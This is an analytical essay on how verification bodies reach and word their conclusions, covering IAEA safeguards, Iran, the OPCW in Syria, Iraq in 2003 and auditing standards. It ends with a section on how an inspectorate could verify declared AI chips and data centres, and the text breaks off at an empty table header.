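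Another method simulates the analysts' work with Bayes' rule. The Agency has a technical model that lists the signs each nuclear process tends to produce. Suppose that 60% of states with a secret reprocessing plant would attract attention by buying remote-handling equipment, and that 5% of other states would too. If the starting chance of a secret plant is 10%, such a purchase raises it to 57%. If the starting chance is 1%, it rises only to 11%. With an alarm threshold of 30%, the Agency would act only in the first case. The method therefore needs a starting chance for every state, and there is no agreed way to find one. Giving all states the same starting chance would avoid discrimination, but Listner and his colleagues concede that it would hardly reflect reality.

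One could also estimate p from past cases by comparing the violations that the Agency missed with all known violations. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the Agency detected violations in only one of the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, which would put p at 25%. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. The count also leaves out violations that nobody has discovered, so it tends to overstate the Agency's past performance, but it ignores any improvement in the Agency's methods since then.

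The last proposal divides the analysts' work into five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on the information. If each stage independently loses 10% of the relevant cases, the whole chain loses 41%. This division helps find weak points, since an analyst cannot recognise a plant in an image that nobody ordered, but someone still has to supply the error rate for each stage.

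None of these methods yields a number that anyone should put in the formula with confidence. Two years later, in *How Much is Enough*, Renda, Cojazzi and Kim (2016) approached the problem through search theory, the mathematics of allocating effort when looking for a hidden object. They still called the balance of effort between declared and undeclared routes unresolved, and warned that an inspectorate that underestimates a state's capabilities may miss a programme or find it too late.

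### What the Agency measures instead

The IAEA (2018) acknowledged the need in its research plan. Among its 15 most important missing or incomplete capabilities, it listed the ability to work out the frequency and intensity of checks from performance targets and to determine detection probabilities. Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019), who all worked for the American government, one of the Agency's main supporters, argued in *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* that such targets must rest on "genuine metrics of safeguards effectiveness".

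The 2024 planning procedure uses visits and desk reviews to pursue its targets for undeclared steps. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, had inferred from the Agency's presentations that it would express such targets as how often it would carry out particular analyses and, where possible, visits.

A target for how often to carry out a review measures effort. If the target is to review a state's trade records twice a year, an analyst meets it by doing two reviews, even if a smuggler's purchases would never appear in those records. More reviews presumably catch more smugglers, and a common standard at least keeps the Agency from neglecting a state by accident. But nobody can convert "twice a year" into a value for p without evidence about how often such a review catches a smuggler. Roberts found the same weakness in the older goals for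 declared material. In his four cases, the Agency seemed to have met its formal targets for timely detection while the states went on violating their obligations.

So Hibbs and colleagues have part of an answer. The Agency now has a measure for its search for undeclared activity, but it has not published the probability that this search would detect such activity.

### Discoveries between 2002 and 2007

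Without a reliable estimate of p, the next best evidence comes from states that did hide something. Four such cases came to light in the decade after those of Iraq and North Korea, all in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force.

| State | What came to light | Who revealed it | Additional protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, August 2002 | An enrichment plant and a heavy-water plant, both under construction | An exiled opposition group, at a press conference | No |
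| Libya, December 2003 | A programme to enrich uranium for weapons | Libya, after secret talks with Britain and the United States | No |
| South Korea, August 2004 | Laboratory experiments with enrichment and plutonium | South Korea, in connection with its first declaration under the protocol | Since February 2004 |
| Syria, September 2007 | A building that was very likely a reactor | Israel, by bombing it; the United States later released intelligence | No |

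The Agency's Director General gave the conclusion for 2001 in a statement published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. The Agency had found no indication that any of the 141 states with safeguards agreements, including these four, had diverted material or other items placed under safeguards. South Korea had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, and Iran and Libya had been doing undeclared work for years. As with Iraq, the conclusion did not cover any of this work.

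The cases differ widely in seriousness. South Korea's laser experiments produced about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, far below the significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235. Libya had bought enrichment equipment and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, during the talks, Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya diverted to an Italian port, which made it hard for Libya to continue its denials.

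Iran's secret construction of an enrichment plant was not clearly a breach, because the reporting rules it then followed required it to describe a new plant only six months before bringing nuclear material into it. The Agency established breaches later, when its inspectors investigated after a tip from outside and found that Iran had imported uranium and experimented with it for years without declaring either.

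The Agency had never publicly raised doubts about Dair Alzour, in Syria, before Israel destroyed a building there in September 2007. The United States did not give the Agency its information about the building until the following April, by which time Syria had already cleared the site. The Director General did not judge that the building was very likely a reactor until May 2011, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

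The Agency did not make the initial discovery in public in any of the four cases. This poor record suggests a low value for p under comprehensive agreements alone. It is much weaker evidence about the search that leads to the broader conclusion, because Iran, Libya and Syria had no additional protocol and South Korea's had been in force for only six months. South Korea's disclosure counts somewhat in the protocol's favour, because the new duty to report research led the government to reveal the experiments. But the government could have kept quiet, and the inspectors would then have had to find traces of 0.2 grams.

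### Has a state cheated while it held the broader conclusion?

The Board has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The findings on the first three date from 1991 to 1993, before the broader conclusion existed. The other three had no additional protocol in force when they committed the violations, so they could not have held the broader conclusion then. The Board has therefore never found a state in non-compliance for something it did while it held the broader conclusion.

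Lesser breaches are harder to rule out. The Board expressed serious concern about South Korea but made no finding of non-compliance. Goldschmidt, who headed the Agency's safeguards department when the South Korean and Egyptian cases arose, asks in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* why the Board did not report either country to the Security Council. He also complains that the meaning of "non-compliance" is still unsettled after more than 35 years. A clean record therefore depends partly on what the Board chooses to call a violation.

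For 2019, the IAEA (2020) reported that it could no longer draw the broader conclusion for one state. As with Ukraine, losing the conclusion is not evidence of a violation.

Under Listner's counting method, the clean record cannot be used to estimate p. Among states with the broader conclusion, there are no known violations that the Agency detected and none that it missed, so the estimated success rate is zero divided by zero, not 100%. The record would look the same if all of these states were honest or if two of them had hidden programmes that nobody has found. Most of them probably are honest, since a government that wants a bomb has little reason to volunteer for wider inspections. That is a reason to start with a low h, but it doesn't help to estimate p.

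### The case for relying on it

Defenders of the broader conclusion can start from the assumption that violations leave traces inspectors should be able to detect. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, this assumption underlies every safeguards conclusion. A path with several secret steps gives inspectors several chances to detect it, so a 10% chance at each of four steps comes to 34% overall.

But if the same tunnel, smugglers and small circle of officials conceal all four, the overall chance of detection may be closer to 10% than to 34%. Concentrating the programme makes it more vulnerable to a single defector or satellite image, though spreading it out makes it easier to notice.

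Safeguards can also work without catching anyone, by deterring states that might otherwise have cheated. Listner and his colleagues model this as a game in which the state weighs the benefit of success against the cost of exposure. If success is worth g to the state and exposure costs it c, cheating does not pay when

p > g / (g + c).

If exposure would hurt a state four times as much as success would help it, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A trading nation that depends on imported reactor fuel is probably in this position. If success would help four times as much as exposure would hurt, the Agency needs an 80% chance of detection. This may be true of a government that thinks only a bomb can save it from invasion, which is the kind that most worries other governments. Deterrence therefore works best on the states that were least likely to cheat anyway. What governments do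 after exposure matters as much as the search, because it determines c, the harm that exposure does to the state.

Finally, foreign intelligence services also search for undeclared programmes. If the Agency has a 34% chance of finding a programme and these services have an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 67%. The discoveries in Libya and Syria support this defence of the wider system. They give less support to the Agency's own conclusion, which can reflect foreign intelligence only if governments choose to share it. In the Syrian case, they shared nothing until the building had been destroyed.

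### A definite sentence for an uncertain judgement

Critics can fairly object that the categorical statement "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" conceals how uncertain the judgement behind it is. Hibbs and colleagues report that the Agency acknowledged in a less prominent place, its 2002 framework for integrated safeguards, that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty. They suggest that the yearly report might repeat the point.

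The IAEA's wording used to claim even more. Its statement for 2003 described the conclusion as being that all nuclear material "has been placed under safeguards" and either remained in peaceful activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for. A forgotten jar of uranium salts would have made that literally false. The present wording could be true despite such a jar, but it still expresses no uncertainty.

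The doubt matters more when one considers all the conclusions together. Suppose that the Agency is 99% sure of each of the 75 states that now hold the broader conclusion, and that any errors are independent. There is then a 53% chance that at least one of the 75 conclusions is wrong. Governments can reasonably rely on the conclusion about any one state, but should still expect at least one to prove wrong eventually.

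However, publishing a probability for each state would be worse. The Agency would have to choose a starting probability for every government, which amounts to grading them by how suspicious they look, and it has promised its members not to grade them. Its figures would also seem far more exact than its methods allow. A plain verdict also has some merit, because the Board has to decide whether to act, and a government could not sensibly defend itself against an accusation based on "a 7% chance".

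These objections apply mainly to h, the starting chance. The detection probability p describes the Agency's own work, so the Agency could say more about p without judging anyone's honesty. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), the collection by Russian and American experts that includes the paper by Hibbs and colleagues, recommends putting data on performance targets and effectiveness into the yearly report. Several of the experts also wanted the Agency to revive a classified technical report that it used to give member states. Keeping such a report confidential makes sense, because a public list of weakly covered routes would help a state that wanted to cheat.

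Governments could then supply their own h. If one government thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour has a secret programme and another thinks 50%, a clean search with a detection probability of 50% should lower their estimates to 0.5% and 33%. At present both receive the same sentence and have to guess how good the search was.

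## What does a verification body say when it cannot conclude?

Even a well-designed search supports no conclusion if inspectors cannot carry it out. For 2025, the Agency drew no conclusion for 11 states, drew one for only part of Iran's declared material, and again withheld the broader conclusion from Ukraine. It did not report that any of these states had diverted material.

### Ukraine and the 11 states without a conclusion

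Ukraine held the broader conclusion before the war. It lost it because inspectors can no longer reach some of its declared material, for reasons outside Ukraine's control. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, the EU regretted that the Agency was "again" unable to draw the conclusion for 2025, which means the Agency had also been unable to draw it for at least one earlier year.

The Agency has to be satisfied about a state's declared material before it can draw a conclusion about all of the state's material, which explains why Ukraine lacks the broader conclusion. It is less clear why Ukraine kept the narrower conclusion about declared material. The Agency had made a similar allowance for Syria in 2014, when it could not visit a small declared stock and relied on other information. Presumably it judged that it knew enough about the material in Ukraine too. But anyone who reads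 only that Ukraine's declared material "remained in peaceful activities" would not know that inspectors had been unable to reach some of it.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the 11 states still have the original small quantities protocol, which the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, considers too limited to support a "credible and soundly-based" conclusion. These states have not turned inspectors away, and each could solve the problem by exchanging letters with the Agency to adopt the revised text or by giving up its protocol.

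The Agency used to draw conclusions for such states and stopped because it had raised its own standard. A government that compares the yearly reports could easily think that these states had begun to behave worse.

### Iran before the strikes

Iran and its critics disagree about what caused the loss of access, so the order of events matters. On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the Board an assessment of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. Later that year, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) summarised the assessment, which found that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at several places, might still have undeclared material, and had given the Agency only limited help in clearing this up. The inquiry had begun with traces of uranium that inspectors found at undeclared sites and that Iran did not explain, according to The Straits Times'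 *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the Agency could not confirm that all of Iran's nuclear material was still in peaceful use. The second finding was about the limits of the Agency's knowledge rather than Iran's conduct. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted material to a weapon.

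At that point the doubts were mainly about completeness, as the Agency suspected that Iran had left things out of its declarations. Inspectors were at Iran's declared facilities almost every day and knew the declared stock well. The Agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this. Iran's declaration of its most sensitive material was therefore probably correct.

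### The strikes and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA (2025) reported to the Board in September that the Agency had stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. By the end of June, the Agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The Agency, not Iran, had first interrupted the inspections, but by the time it was ready to return, Iran was keeping it out of the bombed sites.

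The Agency assesses that the attacks affected eight of Iran's 22 declared facilities, seven of which contained nuclear material, and left 13 unaffected. The remaining facility was an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had announced only on 12 June. The Agency had planned its first visit for the next day but had to cancel it when the bombing started. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

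Iran might have had to describe the plant earlier under a rule called modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build. Iran accepted this rule in 2003 and stopped applying it in February 2021. The Agency maintains that Iran could not suspend the rule on its own. Without such early notice, a single missed visit left inspectors with no first-hand knowledge of the plant.

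At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is why people often say the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In July 2025, the Agency reminded Iran that it aimed to detect the diversion of even one significant quantity of such material within a month. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not seen the stock for 17 months.

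The Agency has had to rely on satellite images instead. They showed "regular vehicular activity" around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026). Trucks may be moving uranium out, or workers may be clearing rubble. The images cannot show which, or how much uranium is in the tunnel.

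Even if Iran let the inspectors back in tomorrow and cooperated fully, they could not go back and monitor the months they missed, and some uncertainty could remain. They would first need a new declaration from Iran, in the form of the special report that the safeguards agreement requires, and would then have to find and measure the material. Suppose they accounted for 400 kg and Iran said the other 40.9 kg was lost in the bombing. That 40.9 kg contains about 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. It might be under a collapsed building or in a workshop elsewhere, and the inspectors might never be able to prove which.

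### One state, two results

On 9 September 2025, Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran then let inspectors into some of the unaffected facilities. It declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran's stock, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the Agency's later report. By the end of February 2026, inspectors had nevertheless visited every unaffected facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction.

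For 2025 the Agency therefore divided its conclusion. At the unaffected facilities it had found no indication that Iran had diverted declared material or made anything undeclared, and it concluded that the declared material there had remained in peaceful activities. It drew no conclusion about the material at the bombed facilities, as Sada El-Balad reported. This was more informative than a single verdict. A favourable verdict would have covered uranium that nobody had checked, while refusing any conclusion would have left out what inspectors had established at the unaffected facilities. But the Agency drew no conclusion about the highly enriched uranium that worries governments most, so its favourable conclusion about the other material did little to reassure them.

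### The referral and the report of November 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the Agency again suspended its inspections. Since then, inspectors have visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant but none of Iran's other key facilities. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under the Agency's supervision, but in July President Donald Trump declared it over.

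On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments that proposed the resolution called the referral the procedural step that the Agency's Statute requires after a finding of non-compliance. By their account, the Board was acting on what it had found before the war. The practical effect will probably be small, because Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

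In his next report, dated 13 November, Grossi made the plainest statement so far, that the Agency could not conclude that there had been "no diversion" of the material Iran had declared (quoted in The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The impasse continued at the Board's meeting on 19 November, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

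### "Cannot conclude there was no diversion"

Grossi's statement "We cannot conclude that there was no diversion" is easy to misread as a claim that Iran diverted uranium. It describes only what the inspectors know, and it would be true whether every kilogram was still in the tunnel at Isfahan or Iran had moved half of it. To say that there was diversion, inspectors would need evidence, such as a missing cylinder that later turned up in a secret plant.

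The Agency's statement implies little by itself, as the rule for revising a probability after a clean search shows. If nobody searches, the detection probability is zero and the probability of a violation does not change. A government that put the chance of diversion at 10% before the inspectors left should still put it at 10% if it learns only that they have left.

A refusal of access can be evidence of diversion. Suppose that 90% of states that had diverted material would keep inspectors out, but only 5% of innocent states would. A refusal would then raise the chance of diversion from 10% to 67%. Now suppose that the state has just been bombed, and that 60% of innocent states would also refuse after an attack. The refusal would then raise the chance from 10% to only about 14%. Much of the argument about Iran is in effect about how likely an innocent state would be to refuse in these circumstances,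 and no one has a reliable way to estimate that.

Under the standard agreement, the Board may report a state to the Security Council without waiting for an estimate if it finds that the Agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion. Without such a rule, a state could escape consequences by locking out the inspectors before they found anything. The Board made this finding about North Korea in 1993. The rule treats loss of verification as serious in itself, but not as proof of a bomb programme.

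According to Fakti's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran*, Grossi wrote that there was no evidence that Iran was building a nuclear bomb, but that he could not confirm that its programme was exclusively peaceful.

### Iran's reply

Iran denies that it has violated its obligations. Its foreign ministry spokesman argued in September that what the Board calls non-compliance is a result of the American and Israeli attacks, as reported in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which concerned the uranium traces, because the Board made it the day before the first attack.

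Iran has a better argument about access. It told the Agency in February that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and in November that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. It also says it will resume full safeguards once conditions permit. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has followed findings by the Agency twice in 18 months. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. A government in this position may fear that if it tells inspectors where its uranium is, the information will also reach those who would bomb it. The Agency has promised to protect confidential information, but Iran has to decide whether to believe that promise.

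The Agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The four Western governments add that there is now no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied at the Board meeting of 19 November that holding Iran responsible confused cause and effect and blamed the victim.

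Even if Iran were entirely right about who is to blame, the Agency could not change its finding, because inspectors cannot vouch for uranium they have not seen. For the same reason, they cannot vouch for some of the material Ukraine has declared, although hardly anyone blames Ukraine for this.

### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on these weapons, was blunter about Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of air strikes, and declared its stocks. For years, OPCW staff reported that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete.

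With this wording, the OPCW criticises the declaration itself, whereas the IAEA, in its wording on Iran, describes what its inspectors cannot do. The OPCW could go further because its experts had found gaps and contradictions in Syria's account, and traces of chemicals that Syria could not explain. They could say that something was wrong with the declaration, but not what was missing or how much. Similarly, the IAEA knew in 1992 that North Korea's plutonium and waste did not match.

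The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor promised to help find what was left of Assad's chemical weapons programme. An OPCW team that arrived in early May 2026 searched places that Assad's government had never declared and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several of them (WTOP News, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there are about 100 more.

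Syria's mission to the OPCW gave more precise figures, according to the news site Arab48: 54 bombs like those Assad's forces dropped on Ltamenah in 2017, and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those they fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013. The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, but it also said that OPCW inspectors had checked the weapons before Syrian teams moved them into storage. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself", according to *Syria*, a UN News report reprinted by Eurasia Review. To support that objection, he would need to explain how the munitions came to be in Syria.

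The OPCW's judgement had therefore been right for about twelve years, but it had not enabled anyone to find the weapons. That took a government willing to open the sites and hand over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Syria has since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Ibrahim (2026) reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, commended Syria's cooperation on 24 November.

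The account is still incomplete despite Syria's cooperation. France told the Security Council that the finds were only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. The present government may not know everything its predecessor hid, so it could submit an incomplete declaration in good faith. The OPCW could then describe that declaration in the same words as the previous government's, even though the previous government lied.

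### Iraq in 2003

Iraq shows how governments can misread an honest list of open questions. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspectors then returned under Hans Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, the UN commission for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it claimed to have destroyed its banned weapons years before, much of this in 1991 without UN inspectors present and with few usable records.

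The commission compared Iraq's accounts. For example, Iraq declared that it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but a document from its air force put the figure at 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix described this quantity as unaccounted for, and on 14 February 2003 he warned the Council, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." He added that the possibility was not excluded.

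In early March the commission circulated a 173-page working document that sorted the unresolved issues into 29 groups, to help the inspectors choose their most important remaining tasks. France, Germany and Russia also treated the open issues as tasks still to be done, and wanted inspections to continue. Blix thought the key tasks would take months.

The American and British governments read them as evidence for war. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had already cited the 6,500 bombs to the Council in February, alongside intelligence that he said showed existing stocks. On 18 March, two days before the invasion began, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament about the document and its 29 areas. He called the claim that Iraq had destroyed the weapons on its own "palpably absurd".

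The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, judged in 2004 that Iraq had indeed destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The team found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions.

The Council had required Iraq to account for the weapons, and Iraq had not done so, which gave the two governments a legal argument whether or not the weapons existed. But Powell and Blair also wrongly treated the gap in the records as a sign of real weapons. A 1,000-tonne gap on paper can come from an arithmetic mistake, bad record-keeping or secret destruction, just as material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant can come from measurement error.

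In both Iraq and Syria, inspectors found gaps in the declaration and had reason to distrust the government. Syria had hidden weapons, whereas Iraq's missing stocks no longer existed. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the inspectors' wording. The inspectors' lists of missing items were useful for deciding where to look next, but they gave no probability that the items existed.

The IAEA had gone further in its own field. On 7 March 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that after three months of inspections, the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. This finding came from a search, and it deserved more weight than it received.

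### How auditors report what they could not check

Financial auditors face the same problem and have fixed terms for it. International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, sets out when an auditor must not give a clean opinion. The international standards call a clean opinion "unmodified", while American standards for listed companies still use the older term "unqualified".

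The auditor has to determine whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and whether the problem is confined or pervasive (roughly, affecting the accounts as a whole).

| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

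In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair "except for" the "effects" of an error, or the "possible effects" of something the auditor lacked the evidence to check. Readers can therefore tell from the word "possible" that the auditor was missing evidence and had not found an error. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts do not give a fair picture. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why.

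By these definitions, the result for the 11 states resembles a disclaimer, and the OPCW's wording on Syria is close to an adverse opinion. Blix's list was closer to the queries an auditor sends a company before forming an opinion, but two governments presented it as though it were the final report.

The split conclusion on Iran looks like a qualified opinion for lack of evidence, but an auditor might not have been allowed to write it. If the missing evidence is pervasive, the auditor must disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The auditor may not give a clean opinion on individual items in the same report, because readers could take it as partial approval of the whole. Nearly all the uranium that governments worry about was in the unverified part, so the gap is arguably pervasive. The Agency's choice is still defensible, since it named the part it could not check and its members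 needed to know the results from the rest. But it allowed a government to quote the favourable part on its own, which the auditors' rule is meant to prevent.

Auditors also distinguish whether evidence is missing because of circumstances beyond the company's control, such as a fire that destroyed its records, because of the nature or timing of the audit, or because management refused access. The auditor has to describe the cause, but it does not change the form of the opinion. If management is responsible, the auditor must ask it to remove the restriction and, if it refuses, normally take the matter to those who oversee management. If the resulting gap could be pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful. The Agency cannot resign from Iran, so its nearest equivalent is to report to the Board, which can take the matter to the Security Council.

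Bombing stopped the inspections in Iran, and Iran has prolonged the interruption. The phrase "lack of cooperation" omits the bombing, while "the situation created by the attacks" omits Iran's role in prolonging the interruption. A careful report would date both causes.

Clean results also differ in how much work supports them. An audit gives reasonable assurance, which the standards define as high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. A review gives limited assurance. The accountant does less work, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the accounts are wrong. ISAE 3000 (Revised) uses the same two levels for other kinds of information, and ISSA 5000 uses them for sustainability reports covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Both standards require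 a limited-assurance report to summarise the work done and tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement.

The IAEA's broader conclusion combines limited and reasonable assurance. Its finding of "no indication" sounds like limited assurance, but the Agency uses that finding to support a statement about all nuclear material, which sounds like reasonable assurance. An accountant who made a positive statement on that basis would have to show that the work was extensive enough to support it.

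## What could an AI inspectorate confirm about declared data centres and chips?

How positive a statement an AI inspectorate could make would likewise depend on the work it had done, and that work would vary with what the state had declared. A declaration of holdings would list each data centre, its power supply, and the types, numbers and serial numbers of its chips. A declaration of use would describe what the chips did. The main uses are training, in which a company adjusts a new AI model using large amounts of data, and inference, in which it runs a finished model for its users.

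Inspectors could check declared holdings of chips much as they check cans of plutonium, by counting them. Counting would not show how the chips had been used, because a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) shows why declarations of use are also more sensitive. To enforce almost any rule about AI models, an inspectorate has to identify the models, data and code the operator used so that it can test them. These are among the operator's most valuable secrets, and anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it. A list of chip serial numbers reveals how much computing power a state has, but nobody could use it to build a rival product.

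The inspectorate would have to confirm both that models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims and that they meet the agreement's requirements, such as passing a safety test. Both checks are needed because an operator could submit a different model for testing from the one it runs.

### Counting chips and testing that they are genuine

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement would have to specify which types of chip a state must declare. The paper covers only chips built for AI and leaves out consumer graphics cards. If an agreement did the same, a state would not have to declare a warehouse full of them.

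Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure that no chips leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

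Inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the state's list and, if possible, with the manufacturer's sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips and a documented chain of custody for each one. But a state that had moved chips to a secret site could leave dummies with copied labels in the racks, so inspectors would also need to test the chips.

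Inspectors could give a chip a task whose answer they know and time how long it takes. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that rounding errors in the chip's answer can also identify its type. Computers round numbers after almost every addition, so the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and different types of chip add in different orders. When Cankaya ran the same model with the same software on different cards of one type, the results matched to the last bit.

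This fingerprint identifies the type of chip but not the individual chip. One genuine chip could therefore produce the fingerprints for a hundred dummies unless inspectors tested all the chips in their sample at the same time and cut them off from the network. Inspectors would also have to time the responses, because Cankaya's software can reproduce the fingerprint on an ordinary processor, though far more slowly.

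It is much harder to show that nobody has tampered with a genuine chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who could alter a chip during design or manufacture. An altered chip can still be counted, so tampering hardly matters for a count, but it matters a great deal if the inspectorate wants to rely on records that the chip itself produces.

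Power and cooling provide a rougher check. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. If a site declares 100,000 H100s but has a supply of only 40 megawatts, it can't run them all at full load, and some of them may be dummies. Inspectors could also ask the operator to run every chip at once and measure the total power draw. If 5,000 chips were missing, the load would be 3.5 megawatts too low, but the operator could make up the difference with heaters or older chips.

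Seals would be less useful in a data centre than in a plutonium store, because technicians have to keep opening the servers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from published data on a large training run that unexpected failures occur about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have 48 failures a day. Even if only one in ten required opening a server, technicians would break about five seals a day. Inspectors would therefore need cameras at the exits and a record of every chip that enters or leaves. Since chips can be counted, that record should balance exactly.

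Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to check a chip's location without a visit. The chip would use a secret key stored inside it to sign replies to servers in several places, and the servers would time each reply. A reply within one millisecond would mean the chip was at most 150 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. The method would reveal only the chip's general location, but anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably requires better chip security first.

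### How many of 100,000 chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, and the inspectorate wants a 95% chance of detecting that some are missing or are dummies. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors need to check 60 chips if 5,000 are missing or dummies, 598 if 500 are, and 5,816 if 50 are.

Governments have not agreed how many missing chips would matter, so there is no counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity. Scher and Thiergart mention that a group of 5,000 chips could be combined with others in a large training run spread over several sites. If inspectors should aim to detect about 5,000 missing chips, the check would need very few resources.

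The figures assume that inspectors choose at random from the whole list, can reach every chip they choose, and have a test that never fails. Random choice involves a lot of travel, since 60 picks from chips spread evenly over 20 sites will on average take inspectors to 19 of them. To prevent sites from borrowing chips from each other, inspectors would have to visit several at once or stop all chip movements until they had finished. As with the locked room in the plutonium store, a single hall closed to inspectors, with space for 5,000 chips, could hold every dummy.

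If the test recognised only half of the dummies, the chance of detection with 60 checks would fall from 95% to about 78%. False alarms could be a bigger problem. In a sample of 598 chips from a stock with 500 dummies, inspectors would find about three dummies. If the test wrongly rejected 1% of genuine chips, it would also reject about six genuine chips in that sample. Inspectors would need to run a more careful test on every rejected chip before they accused anyone.

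### What could confirm a declaration of use?

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and physical sensors combined with recomputation of the declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The table covers the technical approaches and lists recomputation and sensors separately.

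| Method | What a clean result would show | Secrets at risk | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
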